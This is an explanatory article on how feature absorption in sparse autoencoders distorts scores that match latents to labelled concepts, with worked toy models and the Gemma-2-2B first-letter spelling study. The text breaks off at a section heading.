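# How absorption distorts scores that match sparse autoencoder latents to labelled concepts

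## Sparse autoencoders, labelled concepts and what absorption means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model or an image model. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person could name, such as Arabic script or words that begin with S. They use SAEs in interpretability research, where the aim is to explain what a neural network computes by looking at its internal state.

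Individual neurons make poor units for this work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains such mixtures by superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, usually spread across many neurons. "Feature" here means a concept that the model itself represents in its activations. Most ways of comparing an SAE with human labels assume that features are directions, an assumption with good support for many concepts.

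Bricken and colleagues also call the hidden units of an SAE features, but Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call them latents in *A is for Absorption*. The hidden units need a separate word so that we can ask whether a given latent matches a given feature, which it sometimes does not.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE takes an activation vector x, computes a vector z of latent activations, and builds a reconstruction x̂ from them:

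z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. Row i of E is the encoder direction of latent i. Its dot product with x, plus the latent's offset, sets how strongly the latent fires. The ReLU function turns negative results into zero, so the latent fires only when the result is positive. Column i of D is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The standard design allows a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ, and absorption depends on this.

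SAEs are usually wide. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained versions with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents. Once there are more directions than dimensions, the same x has infinitely many exact decompositions, and accurate reconstruction alone cannot single one out. The training loss, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write in its standard form, adds a second demand:

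loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all latent activations, multiplied by a coefficient λ that sets the strength of the penalty. Training also keeps the decoder directions at a fixed length. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, without activating fewer latents.

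Researchers reward sparsity partly for a mathematical reason. A long vector z generally can't be recovered from a much shorter x, but recovery becomes possible when most entries of z are zero, a problem studied in compressed sensing. Researchers also assume that any one stretch of text involves few of the concepts a model represents. But sparsity is only a proxy for what they want. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent firing per input, and researchers would learn nothing from it.

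The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The penalty above uses the sum of activations because a raw count has no useful gradient for training. Other designs act on the count more directly. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. In each of these designs, a solution that reconstructs the input equally well with fewer active latents has an advantage.

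### Three ways to match a latent to a label

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers therefore cannot check directly how well an SAE has found them. Instead, they can use labels to check indirectly. A person, or a rule such as one based on a word's spelling, marks each example as having a concept or lacking it, and the researcher looks for the latent that corresponds to the concept. The latent or few latents that the researcher chooses are the main latents for that concept.

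Activation overlap is the most literal method. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) apply it to image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They count a latent as "on" whenever its activation exceeds zero, then compare the resulting string of ones and zeros with the string of labels. In their one-to-one version, they pick the latent with the best agreement. The comparison ignores how strongly a latent fires.

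The second method compares directions. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the model's own activations, without the SAE, to predict the label. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space, and the researcher picks the latent whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained a probe for each letter to predict the first letter of a word, and compared the probes with the latents' encoder directions. For each letter, one or at most two latents had clearly higher similarity than the rest. One could also compare the probe with the decoder directions. The choice matters under absorption because the parent latent's encoder and decoder directions no longer align.

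The third method, k-sparse probing, comes from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They used it on ordinary neurons, and later researchers applied it to SAE latents. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use only k units. Finding the best k out of many thousands is a hard combinatorial problem, so researchers rank the units first and fit a logistic regression on the top k. Karvonen and colleagues rank latents by how much their mean activation differs between examples with and without the concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues train a probe on all latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keep the k latents with the largest weights. With k = 1 the method selects a single latent, and in the spelling task its results were similar to those from cosine similarity. With larger k the probe can combine several latents. This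 helps when the concept is spread over them, but it makes it harder to say what any one of them represents.

All of these methods inherit the weaknesses of the labels. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of probing for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a unit for politicians looks the same as a unit for politics in general. If it contains politicians' names and random words, a unit that seems to detect politicians might just detect people. A label may also fail to correspond to any single feature in the model, so a poor match doesn't prove that the SAE is poor. For example, Chanin suggests that the model could represent "is the letter L" as a combination of two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter.

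### Measures of agreement

Once a latent and a label are both yes-or-no, their agreement fits in a table of four counts. Take 200 words of text, 20 of which start with S, and a latent that fires on 15 words, 12 of them S-words:

| | Starts with S | Does not start with S |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 12 true positives (TP) | 3 false positives (FP) |
| Latent silent | 8 false negatives (FN) | 177 true negatives (TN) |

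The common measures combine these counts differently:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.69 |
| Jaccard index | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 12/23 = 0.52 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of TP / (TP + FN) and TN / (TN + FP) | (0.60 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.79 |

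Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of S-words that the latent catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. The Jaccard index is the overlap of the two sets divided by their union. It equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two scores always rank latents the same way for a single concept, although their averages over many concepts can give different rankings. Neither F1 nor the Jaccard index uses the true negatives. Balanced accuracy does, but it gives the group of examples with the concept the same weight as the group without it, however rare the concept is. Plain accuracy doesn't reweight the groups, so this latent would score 0.945 and one that never fired would still score 0.90.

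Gurnee and colleagues use precision and recall to diagnose what a unit represents. High recall with low precision suggests that the unit represents something broader than the label or mixes several concepts, while the reverse suggests something narrower. For example, when they probed for verbs, they found a neuron that fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Interpreting high precision and low recall this way is sensible, but absorption can produce the same scores in a latent that still looks like the broad concept.

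### Parents, children and absorption

Two concepts form a hierarchy when one (the child) implies the other (the parent), but the parent can occur without the child. For example, "short" is a child of "starts with S" because every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S. Likewise, pig is a child of mammal, and red is a child of colour.

Larger SAEs often divide a broad concept into narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting. Their smallest SAE, with 512 latents, had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three, one responding mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Each covers only part of the original concept, so each has low recall for the label "base64". Splitting need not do much harm, since a person can recognise the parts and recombine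 them. Similarly, "starts with L" may split into one latent for capital L and one for lowercase l, and a jump in a k-sparse probe's F1 between k = 1 and k = 2 reveals the split.

Absorption is less orderly. Suppose the model represents the word "short" as the sum of two directions, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". An SAE can reproduce that sum in two ways:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
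|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent fires on | all S-words | S-words other than "short" |
| Parent's latent writes | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Child's latent fires on | "short" | "short" |
| Child's latent writes | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

Both arrangements reconstruct the input perfectly, but the one on the left uses two latents for the word "short" and the one on the right uses one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the one on the right, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prove for a simple model. They also found this pattern for "short" in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The parent's latent has the same decoder direction in both arrangements, but on the right its encoder has changed so that the latent doesn't fire on "short".

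Bricken and colleagues had already seen something similar. Their main latent for Arabic script did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired on exactly those examples. They remarked that rare gaps in a main latent often have this explanation. They did not show that the second latent had taken over the first one's direction, so the example is only suggestive.

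Absorption and splitting both leave a latent with low recall. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call absorption a problematic form of splitting, and they distinguish it by the kind of exceptions the latent has. When a latent for lowercase l misses capital L, the exception follows a simple rule. In absorption, a latent for "starts with S" might miss "short" and a handful of other words, which are "seemingly arbitrary" exceptions because they follow no rule that the latent's visible behaviour would suggest. The boundary is partly a matter of judgement, since what seems arbitrary depends on who is looking.

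Definitions of absorption also vary in strictness. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a set-based definition, under which absorption occurs whenever the parent's latent fails to fire on some part of the child concept. This is easy to check with labels, but it also counts misses that aren't caused by another latent substituting for the parent's, such as those from a threshold that is too high. The stricter definition requires the child's latent to supply the missing direction, which a table of four counts alone cannot establish.

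*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) distinguishes hard absorption, in which the parent's latent does not fire, from soft absorption, in which both latents fire but the child's activation weakens the parent's. It presents the soft form as newly identified, though Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues had already described much the same thing in toy models and called it partial absorption. A matching method that checks only whether a latent's activation is above zero will miss soft absorption.

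### Why a silent gap matters

Bricken and colleagues foresee monitoring as one use for SAEs, in which someone watches a latent and notes when it fires. To check whether a latent is fit for this, people usually read the examples on which it fires most strongly. For the absorbed "starts with S" latent, these would all be S-words, and nothing would look wrong because the examples would not include the S-words on which the latent does not fire.

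An overall score may not reveal the gap either. If the child makes up one in a hundred of the parent's examples, absorbing it completely lowers recall from 1.00 to 0.99, while recall on the child falls to zero. A fully absorbed latent also misses the same word at every occurrence, whereas a noisy detector that misses one case in a hundred will probably catch the same case next time. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues worry about this most for latents that are meant to track bias or deceptive behaviour, where the unnoticed exception could be the case that matters. The child's latent still carries the information, and a linear probe on the model's activations can still recover it, but a person who watches only the parent's latent will not see it.

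### The reverse case

Some authors use "absorption" for nearly the opposite. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, a parent such as fruit and its children apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared direction, so that the parent absorbs the children. Their model gives each child the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction, rᵢ is a direction peculiar to that child, and α sets how large the peculiar part is. With k children active at once, an SAE could use k child latents, at no error and a sparsity cost of λk. Or it could use the parent's latent alone, at a sparsity cost of λ and an error of α²k. The single latent is the cheaper choice when

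λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5 and three active children, the threshold is 0.375. With only one active child there is no threshold, because dropping the child's latent saves nothing and adds error. Each word in first-letter spelling activates only one child, so in this model the collapse would not happen there, although absorption in the other sense is well documented in that task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of absorption differs from the 2024 one. In the "child coding" that they treat as the alternative to absorption, every child's latent writes the parent's direction along with its own, as the child's latent does in the "short" example.

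A child can also lack its own latent because the SAE is too narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and a child. The latent became a blend of the two, with the child's direction about a quarter as prominent as the parent's. This effect, which they call hedging, comes from the reconstruction term of the loss. A higher sparsity penalty did not eliminate it, because mixing in the child does not make the latent fire more often. Widening the SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption.

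Hedging affects the encoder and decoder in similar ways, whereas absorption produces a mismatch between them. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe hedging as a mismatch, and they rule it out in their own SAEs because the median cosine between encoder and decoder directions is 0.94. Hedging should also produce such close agreement, so their check does not exclude it.

From here on, "absorption" by itself means what Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, where the child's latent takes over the parent's direction and the parent's latent activates weakly or not at all on the child's examples. In the reverse case, the child has no latent of its own, whether because of the sparsity penalty or because the autoencoder has too few latents.

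Absorption and the lack of a separate child latent both distort matching, but they affect different labels. Under absorption, the child's label still has an excellent match, but the parent's label loses recall. When the child has no latent of its own, the parent's label may match a latent perfectly, but the child's label has no good match. Suppose that five of the 20 S-words in the earlier example are "short", and that the only relevant latent fires on all 20 S-words and nothing else. It matches "starts with S" perfectly, but for "short" it has a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. Its balanced accuracy for "short" is still 0.96, because the 15 false positives are few compared with the 180 true negatives.

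## How absorption changes each matching score in a two-feature model

A model with one parent feature and one child feature is simple enough that we can calculate every matching score exactly. Chanin and colleagues use such a model to prove that absorption lowers an SAE's training loss. We can also use it to find which scores drop when the parent's latent stops firing on inputs that contain the child, and which stay perfect.

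### Why the loss favours absorption

Call the parent's direction f₁ and the child's direction f₂. They are orthogonal and have length 1. With probability p₁₁ an input contains both features, so that the activation vector is f₁ + f₂. With probability p₁₀ it contains the parent alone, and otherwise it contains neither. The child never occurs without the parent. The SAE has one latent for each feature and no offsets, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

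| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child's latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

Setting δ to 0 or 1 gives the two arrangements shown earlier for the word "short". Values in between give partial absorption, in which the child only weakens the parent's latent.

Let z₁ and z₂ be the activations of the parent's and the child's latents. If only the parent is present, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, and the reconstruction is f₁, as it should be. If both are present, then

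z₁ = (f₁ − δf₂) · (f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ

and z₂ = 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The expected sum of the two activations, which the sparsity penalty acts on, is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

The expected sum falls as δ rises, if the child ever occurs. Since the reconstruction error is zero for every δ, even a tiny sparsity penalty means that δ = 1 minimizes the loss. For example, if the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, then p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, and the expected sum falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1.

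In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow to a length of √(1 + δ²), although training normally holds this length at 1. With the length fixed, the child's latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to write the same vector. The sum of activations on a child input is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily as δ rises, but from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. So the conclusion still holds, but the incentive is weaker. Under an L0 penalty, partial absorption would save nothing, because both latents fire on child inputs at any δ below 1, while full absorption would save one active latent per child input.

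A more serious limitation is that the proof only compares SAEs within this family, and some other arrangement might be better than all of them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, avoids this restriction by working out what any locally optimal solution must look like. He keeps the penalty on the sum of activations and the unit-length decoder directions, and assumes an ideal encoder that produces the best activations for each input. One of his results is that, in such a solution, no latent fires only when another is firing.

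In the two-feature model, whenever δ is below 1, the child's latent fires only when the parent's latent does. If the parent's latent is off, the parent is absent, so the child is absent too and its latent is also off. Dorrell's condition allows such a pair only if their decoder directions are identical, which they aren't. The unabsorbed solution is therefore not a local optimum, at least for an SAE with an ideal encoder. At δ = 1, the two latents never fire together, and the condition holds.

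*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to parents with several children. In its example, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another to the three remaining dog breeds. The paper shows that such patterns can be partial minima of the training loss, where changing one set of weights alone does not reduce the loss. This could explain why absorption persists even in carefully trained SAEs.

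### What trained toy autoencoders learn

Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial activations to see whether training produces the absorbed solution. They gave four features random orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%, always with magnitude 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent per feature, with the correct encoder and decoder directions.

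They then allowed one of the rarer features to occur only with the first, without changing how often either occurred. Absorption appeared between the latents for those two features, and the other two features kept their perfect latents. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post on the same experiments, gives an example input with both parent and child, where the parent's latent was 0 and the child's was 1.42. The two-feature model predicts √2, or about 1.41, for full absorption with a unit-length decoder direction. The post also reports that absorption still occurred with ten features in nine dimensions, where the feature directions had to overlap slightly.

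Features in a real model probably vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's magnitude vary around 1, the parent's latent no longer went completely silent on every child input:

| Parent's magnitude | Child's magnitude | Activation of parent's latent | Activation of child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
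| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

This is partial absorption. The child's latent writes a nearly fixed amount of the parent's direction, whatever the parent's magnitude, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. The numbers closely fit the two-feature model with δ ≈ 0.78 and unit-length decoder directions. The child's latent should then fire at √(1 + 0.78²) ≈ 1.27, and the parent's latent at the parent's magnitude minus 0.78, which is 0.22 and 0.12 for the middle rows. For the last row, this difference is slightly negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero.

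Absorption also occurred with an imperfect hierarchy, in another run where 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent. When both were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 and the child's at 1.05, which corresponds to δ ≈ 0.33. Absorption makes the reconstruction worse here when the child occurs alone, because the child's latent still adds some of the parent's direction.

A stronger sparsity penalty can outweigh that drawback. In the blog post's version of this experiment, raising the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 turned partial absorption into full absorption. The child's latent then fired at 1.40 when the parent was also present and at 0.70 when it wasn't. Its encoder had also started responding to the parent. The post doesn't explain why, but the two activation levels suggest a reason. If the latent's decoder direction is halfway between parent and child, it must fire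 at about 1.41 to reproduce both features, but at only about 0.71 to best approximate the child alone. The encoder can't produce both levels unless it responds to the parent.

The last experiment used a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of the TopK design in which k limits the average number of active latents over a batch rather than the number on each input. There were 12 orthogonal features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15%. Chanin and colleagues set k to 2 and again found clear absorption. (Their figure caption gives k as 12, but that would barely constrain so small an SAE.) An average input contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features, slightly more than k. With full absorption, a single latent represents both parent and child when they occur together, so the SAE can represent every feature with an average of 1.90 active latents,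 which is within the limit.

### Overlap scores and direction scores

The scores from here on are calculations from the model's definitions, not published results. Take 1,000 inputs, 250 with the parent and 50 of those with the child. At δ = 1, the parent's latent fires on the 200 inputs that have the parent without the child:

| | Parent present | Parent absent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent fires | 200 | 0 |
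| Parent's latent silent | 50 | 750 |

Its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 0.80, so its F1 is 0.889. Its Jaccard index is 0.80 and its balanced accuracy is 0.90. The next table compares these overlap scores with direction scores for different degrees of absorption, using the values of δ inferred above. The parent's magnitude stays at 1, and any activation above zero counts as firing.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.33 | δ = 0.78 | δ = 1 |
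|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of parent's latent on child inputs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0 |
| F1, parent's latent with parent's label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.889 |
| Cosine, parent's encoder with f₁ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Cosine, parent's decoder with f₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1, child's latent with child's label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine, child's encoder with f₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
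| Cosine, child's decoder with f₂ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Activation overlap doesn't change until the parent's latent stops firing completely on examples where the child is present, and then it drops suddenly. The encoder cosine falls gradually, so it shows absorption earlier. The decoder cosine for the parent's latent is perfect at every δ, even when the latent misses a fifth of the parent's examples. For the child's latent, the decoder cosine falls even though the latent detects the child perfectly.

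The decoder cosine is still useful when a researcher wants to change the model's behaviour by adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. The parent's latent would add exactly the parent's direction, while the child's latent would add both the parent's and the child's directions, so the decoder cosine ranks the two latents correctly for this purpose. It is misleading only as evidence about when a latent fires.

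All of these methods pick the right latent here, but absorption distorts the score that latent receives and what a reader would conclude from it. At δ = 1, the parent's latent has an encoder cosine of 0.71 with f₁, and the child's latent has 0. With decoder directions the values are 1.00 and 0.71, so the parent's latent still wins, but by a smaller margin.

Another option is to compare each latent's encoder direction with its decoder direction. Under full absorption, the cosine between them is only 0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry could help detect absorption without labels, but they caution that it may have other causes.

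Low recall doesn't show that concepts form a hierarchy, even when another latent clearly fires in place of the expected one. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the toy-model post, trained an SAE with eight latents on four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs. The SAE used a spare latent to represent two of the features together, and the separate latents for those two didn't fire when it did. The two features occur together on 4% of inputs, so if this happens every time, each separate latent has a recall of 0.16/0.20 = 0.80. This is the same recall as for the absorbed parent, although neither feature here implies the other.

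### Probes that combine several latents

Now add the two activations together, weighting the child's by δ. On inputs with the parent alone, z₁ + δz₂ = 1. On inputs with both features it is (1 − δ) + δ = 1, and on inputs with neither it is 0. The combination recovers the parent's label exactly, whatever the value of δ. (If the child's decoder direction has unit length, the weight on z₂ is δ/√(1 + δ²) instead.)

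This works because z₁ + δz₂ is the amount of f₁ in the SAE's reconstruction, and the reconstruction is perfect. For the same reason, a linear probe on all the latents can recover anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction could. Its score measures whether the SAE has preserved the information about a concept, but not whether any one latent represents the concept. With full absorption, a k-sparse probe for the parent scores an F1 of 0.889 at k = 1 and 1.00 at k = 2.

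We might hope to detect absorption from this improvement. But feature splitting produces the same pattern, and how large the improvement is depends on how many children share the gap. Chanin and colleagues treat a rise of more than 0.03 in F1 from one additional latent as splitting, a threshold they chose by inspecting real SAEs. They then count the additional latent among the main latents. Suppose the parent's latent always misses the same 20% of the parent's examples, but the number of equally common children responsible for the gap varies:

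| Absorbed children | Parent's examples covered by each | F1 gained from the first child's latent | Above 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.111 | Yes |
| 2 | 10% | 0.058 | Yes |
| 4 | 5% | 0.030 | Barely |
| 10 | 2% | 0.012 | No |
| 40 | 0.5% | 0.003 | No |

When one large child causes the absorption, the rule mistakes the absorbing latent for part of a split. The probe's F1 becomes perfect, so an absorption measure has no missed examples to count. With forty small children, each latent adds too little to be classed as part of a split, so the main latent keeps its recall of 0.80 and the absorption can still be measured. The rule should work better on first-letter spelling if the missed words are numerous and individually rare.

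A sparse probe also has more trouble finding the children's latents when there are many of them. Karvonen and colleagues rank latents by difference in mean activation. With unit-length decoder directions and full absorption, this difference is 0.80 for the parent's latent and 0.28 for the latent of a single child. With forty children, it is 0.007 for each child's latent. In a real SAE, latents for loosely related concepts could easily rank above the children's, so the probe might need far more than 41 latents to close the gap.

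A higher score at larger k could therefore mean that the concept has split into recognisable parts, that one child has absorbed it, or that the probe is collecting many small exceptions. Inspecting what the added latents fire on would help to distinguish these cases, since the F1 curve alone doesn't separate them.

### Where the firing threshold sits

Under partial absorption, measured recall depends on how strongly a latent has to fire before it counts as "on". Take the parent's latent from the varying-magnitude experiment, which fired at 0.22, 0.12 and 0 on its three child inputs. Suppose that the child's examples are divided equally among these three values, and that the child again accounts for a fifth of the parent's examples:

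| Latent counts as firing above | Recall on the child | Recall on the parent | F1 on the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The SAE is the same in every row, but a researcher who uses a threshold of zero would find a mild gap, while one who ignores activations below a quarter of the usual strength would find complete absorption. Fitting a k-sparse probe to the labels also sets its cutoff. The latent fires at about 1 on parent inputs without the child, which are four times as common as those with it, so the fitted cutoff could well be above 0.22.

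How often the parent's latent is completely silent also depends on how much the parent's magnitude varies. The paper gives a variance of 0.1, while the blog post gives a standard deviation of 0.1. If the magnitudes follow a normal distribution and δ = 0.78, the parent's latent is silent on 1% to 2% of child inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and on about a quarter of them with a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.32). The blog post's figure seems more likely, because with the larger spread the child's latent would often add far too much of the parent's direction, and the sparsity penalty was too weak to make up for such errors.

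A threshold of zero is risky because it counts weak activations, which may have nothing to do with the concept. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent that fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fires weakly on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". With a threshold of zero, the firings on political words would lower the latent's precision for a label about time. Raising the threshold removes them, but it would also remove the weak activations that partial absorption leaves on a child's examples.

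Cao and colleagues studied a test for parent and child latents that they call activation coverage, which is the share of the child latent's firings on which the parent latent also fires. In their example, a latent for the political words wrongly passed with a perfect score as a child of the latent for time. Absorption causes the opposite error. In the two-feature model with a threshold of zero, coverage is 1 for every δ below 1 and falls to 0 at δ = 1, so a test based on parent and child latents firing together would reject a genuine pair exactly when absorption is complete.

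### When the child has no latent of its own

In the reverse case, the parent's latent works perfectly and the child has no latent. Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs contain the parent, and 100 of those also contain the child. The other 400 contain the child's siblings, such as dogs and horses if the parent is "mammal" and the child is "pig". The parent's latent fires on all 500, so for the child's label it has 100 true positives and 400 false positives. Its recall is 1.00, its precision is 0.20 and its F1 is 0.33.

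Whether balanced accuracy reveals the problem depends on which examples serve as negatives. The child is absent from 9,900 inputs, and the latent does not fire on 9,500 of them. Negatives drawn at random from the 9,900 give a balanced accuracy of (1.00 + 0.96)/2 = 0.98. If all the negatives are siblings, the latent fires on every one, and balanced accuracy is 0.50, no better than guessing. If a fraction s of the negatives are siblings, balanced accuracy is 1 − s/2.

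A score of 0.98 here shows only that the latent can distinguish pigs from things that aren't mammals, although most researchers would regard it as strong evidence of a match. F1 can also mislead, because it depends on both the number and the kind of negatives. In a test set with 100 pigs and 100 random negatives, the latent would fire on about four of the negatives, and its F1 would rise from 0.33 to 0.98. If the negatives were 100 siblings, its F1 would be 0.67. A test for a child without its own latent therefore has to include siblings among the negatives.

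Adding latents to the probe has a different effect here than under absorption. If the SAE's reconstruction contains only the parent's direction on these inputs, it lacks the information that would distinguish the child from its siblings. No combination of latents can restore that information, so a probe on all the latents would do worse than one on the model's own activations. Comparing these probes can therefore reveal a lost child, but it misses absorption completely in the two-feature model.

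The loss may not be total, however. In the hedging experiment of Chanin and colleagues, the child was present on a fifth of the parent's inputs, as here, and the single latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. If the direction contains nothing else, its cosines with the child and the parent are about 0.24 and 0.97. Ignoring offsets, a latent that uses this direction as its encoder would fire at 0.97 on the parent alone and at 1.21 when the child is also present. A cutoff between these values would detect the child perfectly, but a cutoff at zero could not distinguish inputs containing the child from the parent's other inputs.

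A cutoff may not help when there are several children. If five equally common siblings contribute equally to the latent's direction, it fires at the same strength on all of them, so no cutoff can separate one from the others. In Zhang and colleagues' model of the reverse case, the strength of the parent's latent reflects how many children are present at once. They tested this on the language model Pythia-160m by combining the activations of up to four children and passing them through an SAE. At layer 6, activation along the parent's direction had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of children. An overlap score would discard this count, which wouldn't identify which children were present anyway.

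In this model, the choice of positives affects an absorbed parent's scores, but the choice of negatives doesn't, because the parent's latent has no false positives. If a test set draws its S-words from ordinary text, a common word such as "short" may account for many of the positives. If it uses a vocabulary list with one entry per word, "short" counts the same as any rare word. The same SAE could have a recall of 0.80 on the first set and 0.99 on the second. Measuring recall separately for each word removes this dependence, and "short" would then have a recall of 0 on both sets.

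## Finding absorbed first-letter tokens by ablation

Measuring recall word by word requires a correct label for every word, and first letters are one of the few concepts that anyone can label correctly. Chanin and colleagues therefore built their study around first-letter spelling. They could list exactly which words a "starts with S" latent missed, then switch off other latents to find which ones represented the letter instead. The study first appeared in 2024, and they later presented it at NeurIPS.

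### The task and the 26 probes

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words treated as single units. A token doesn't show its spelling, so a model has to learn from its training text that "dog" starts with D. Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, using tokens made up only of English letters with an optional leading space. The model was good at naming the first letter of tokens of any length, but it got worse at spelling out longer tokens in full. So when a latent misses a word, it is usually not because the model can't name the word's first letter.

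Chanin and colleagues prompted the model with a few solved examples followed by one to complete. For instance, a prompt might state that "tartan" has the first letter T and "mirth" has the first letter M, then stop just before the letter for "dog". They recorded activations at the token "dog" from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. They trained 26 linear probes, one for each letter, on activations from 80% of the tokens, and evaluated both the probes and the SAEs on the other 20%. Variants such as "short" and "SHORT" are separate tokens, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test is a little easier for the probes than with entirely new words.

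The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of this model. Chanin and colleagues used every residual-stream SAE in the collection with about 16,000 (16k) or 65,000 (65k) latents. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe, which gave 26 first-letter latents per SAE.

### Precision and recall at different L0

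No SAE matched the probes' F1. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. Mean F1 across letters peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. For rare letters such as Z, however, the lowest L0 gave the best F1, and Chanin and colleagues warn against reading an optimal L0 from the averages.

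Absorption lowers recall but not precision, so the low precision at high L0 needs a different explanation, such as latents that mix several concepts.

One might object that the comparison is unfair, since a probe learns from labels for exactly this task and an SAE never sees them. Chanin and colleagues reply that a latent is interpretable only if it behaves as people would expect after looking at what it fires on. These latents look like first-letter detectors, so it is reasonable to test them as first-letter detectors and to count it as a failure when they don't behave that way. The reply is convincing, but it doesn't follow that every good SAE should match the probe's F1. An SAE with separate latents for capital L and lowercase l would score poorly on a one-latent test even if each latent did what it appeared to do.

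Chanin and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these latents. For a given word, they set the latent for its true first letter to zero and set the latent for another letter to its average activation on words that start with that letter. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this substantially shifted the model's answers to the new letter on average, but the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption might explain some of the failures, because setting a latent to zero changes nothing on a word where it is already inactive.

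### Latents 6510 and 1085

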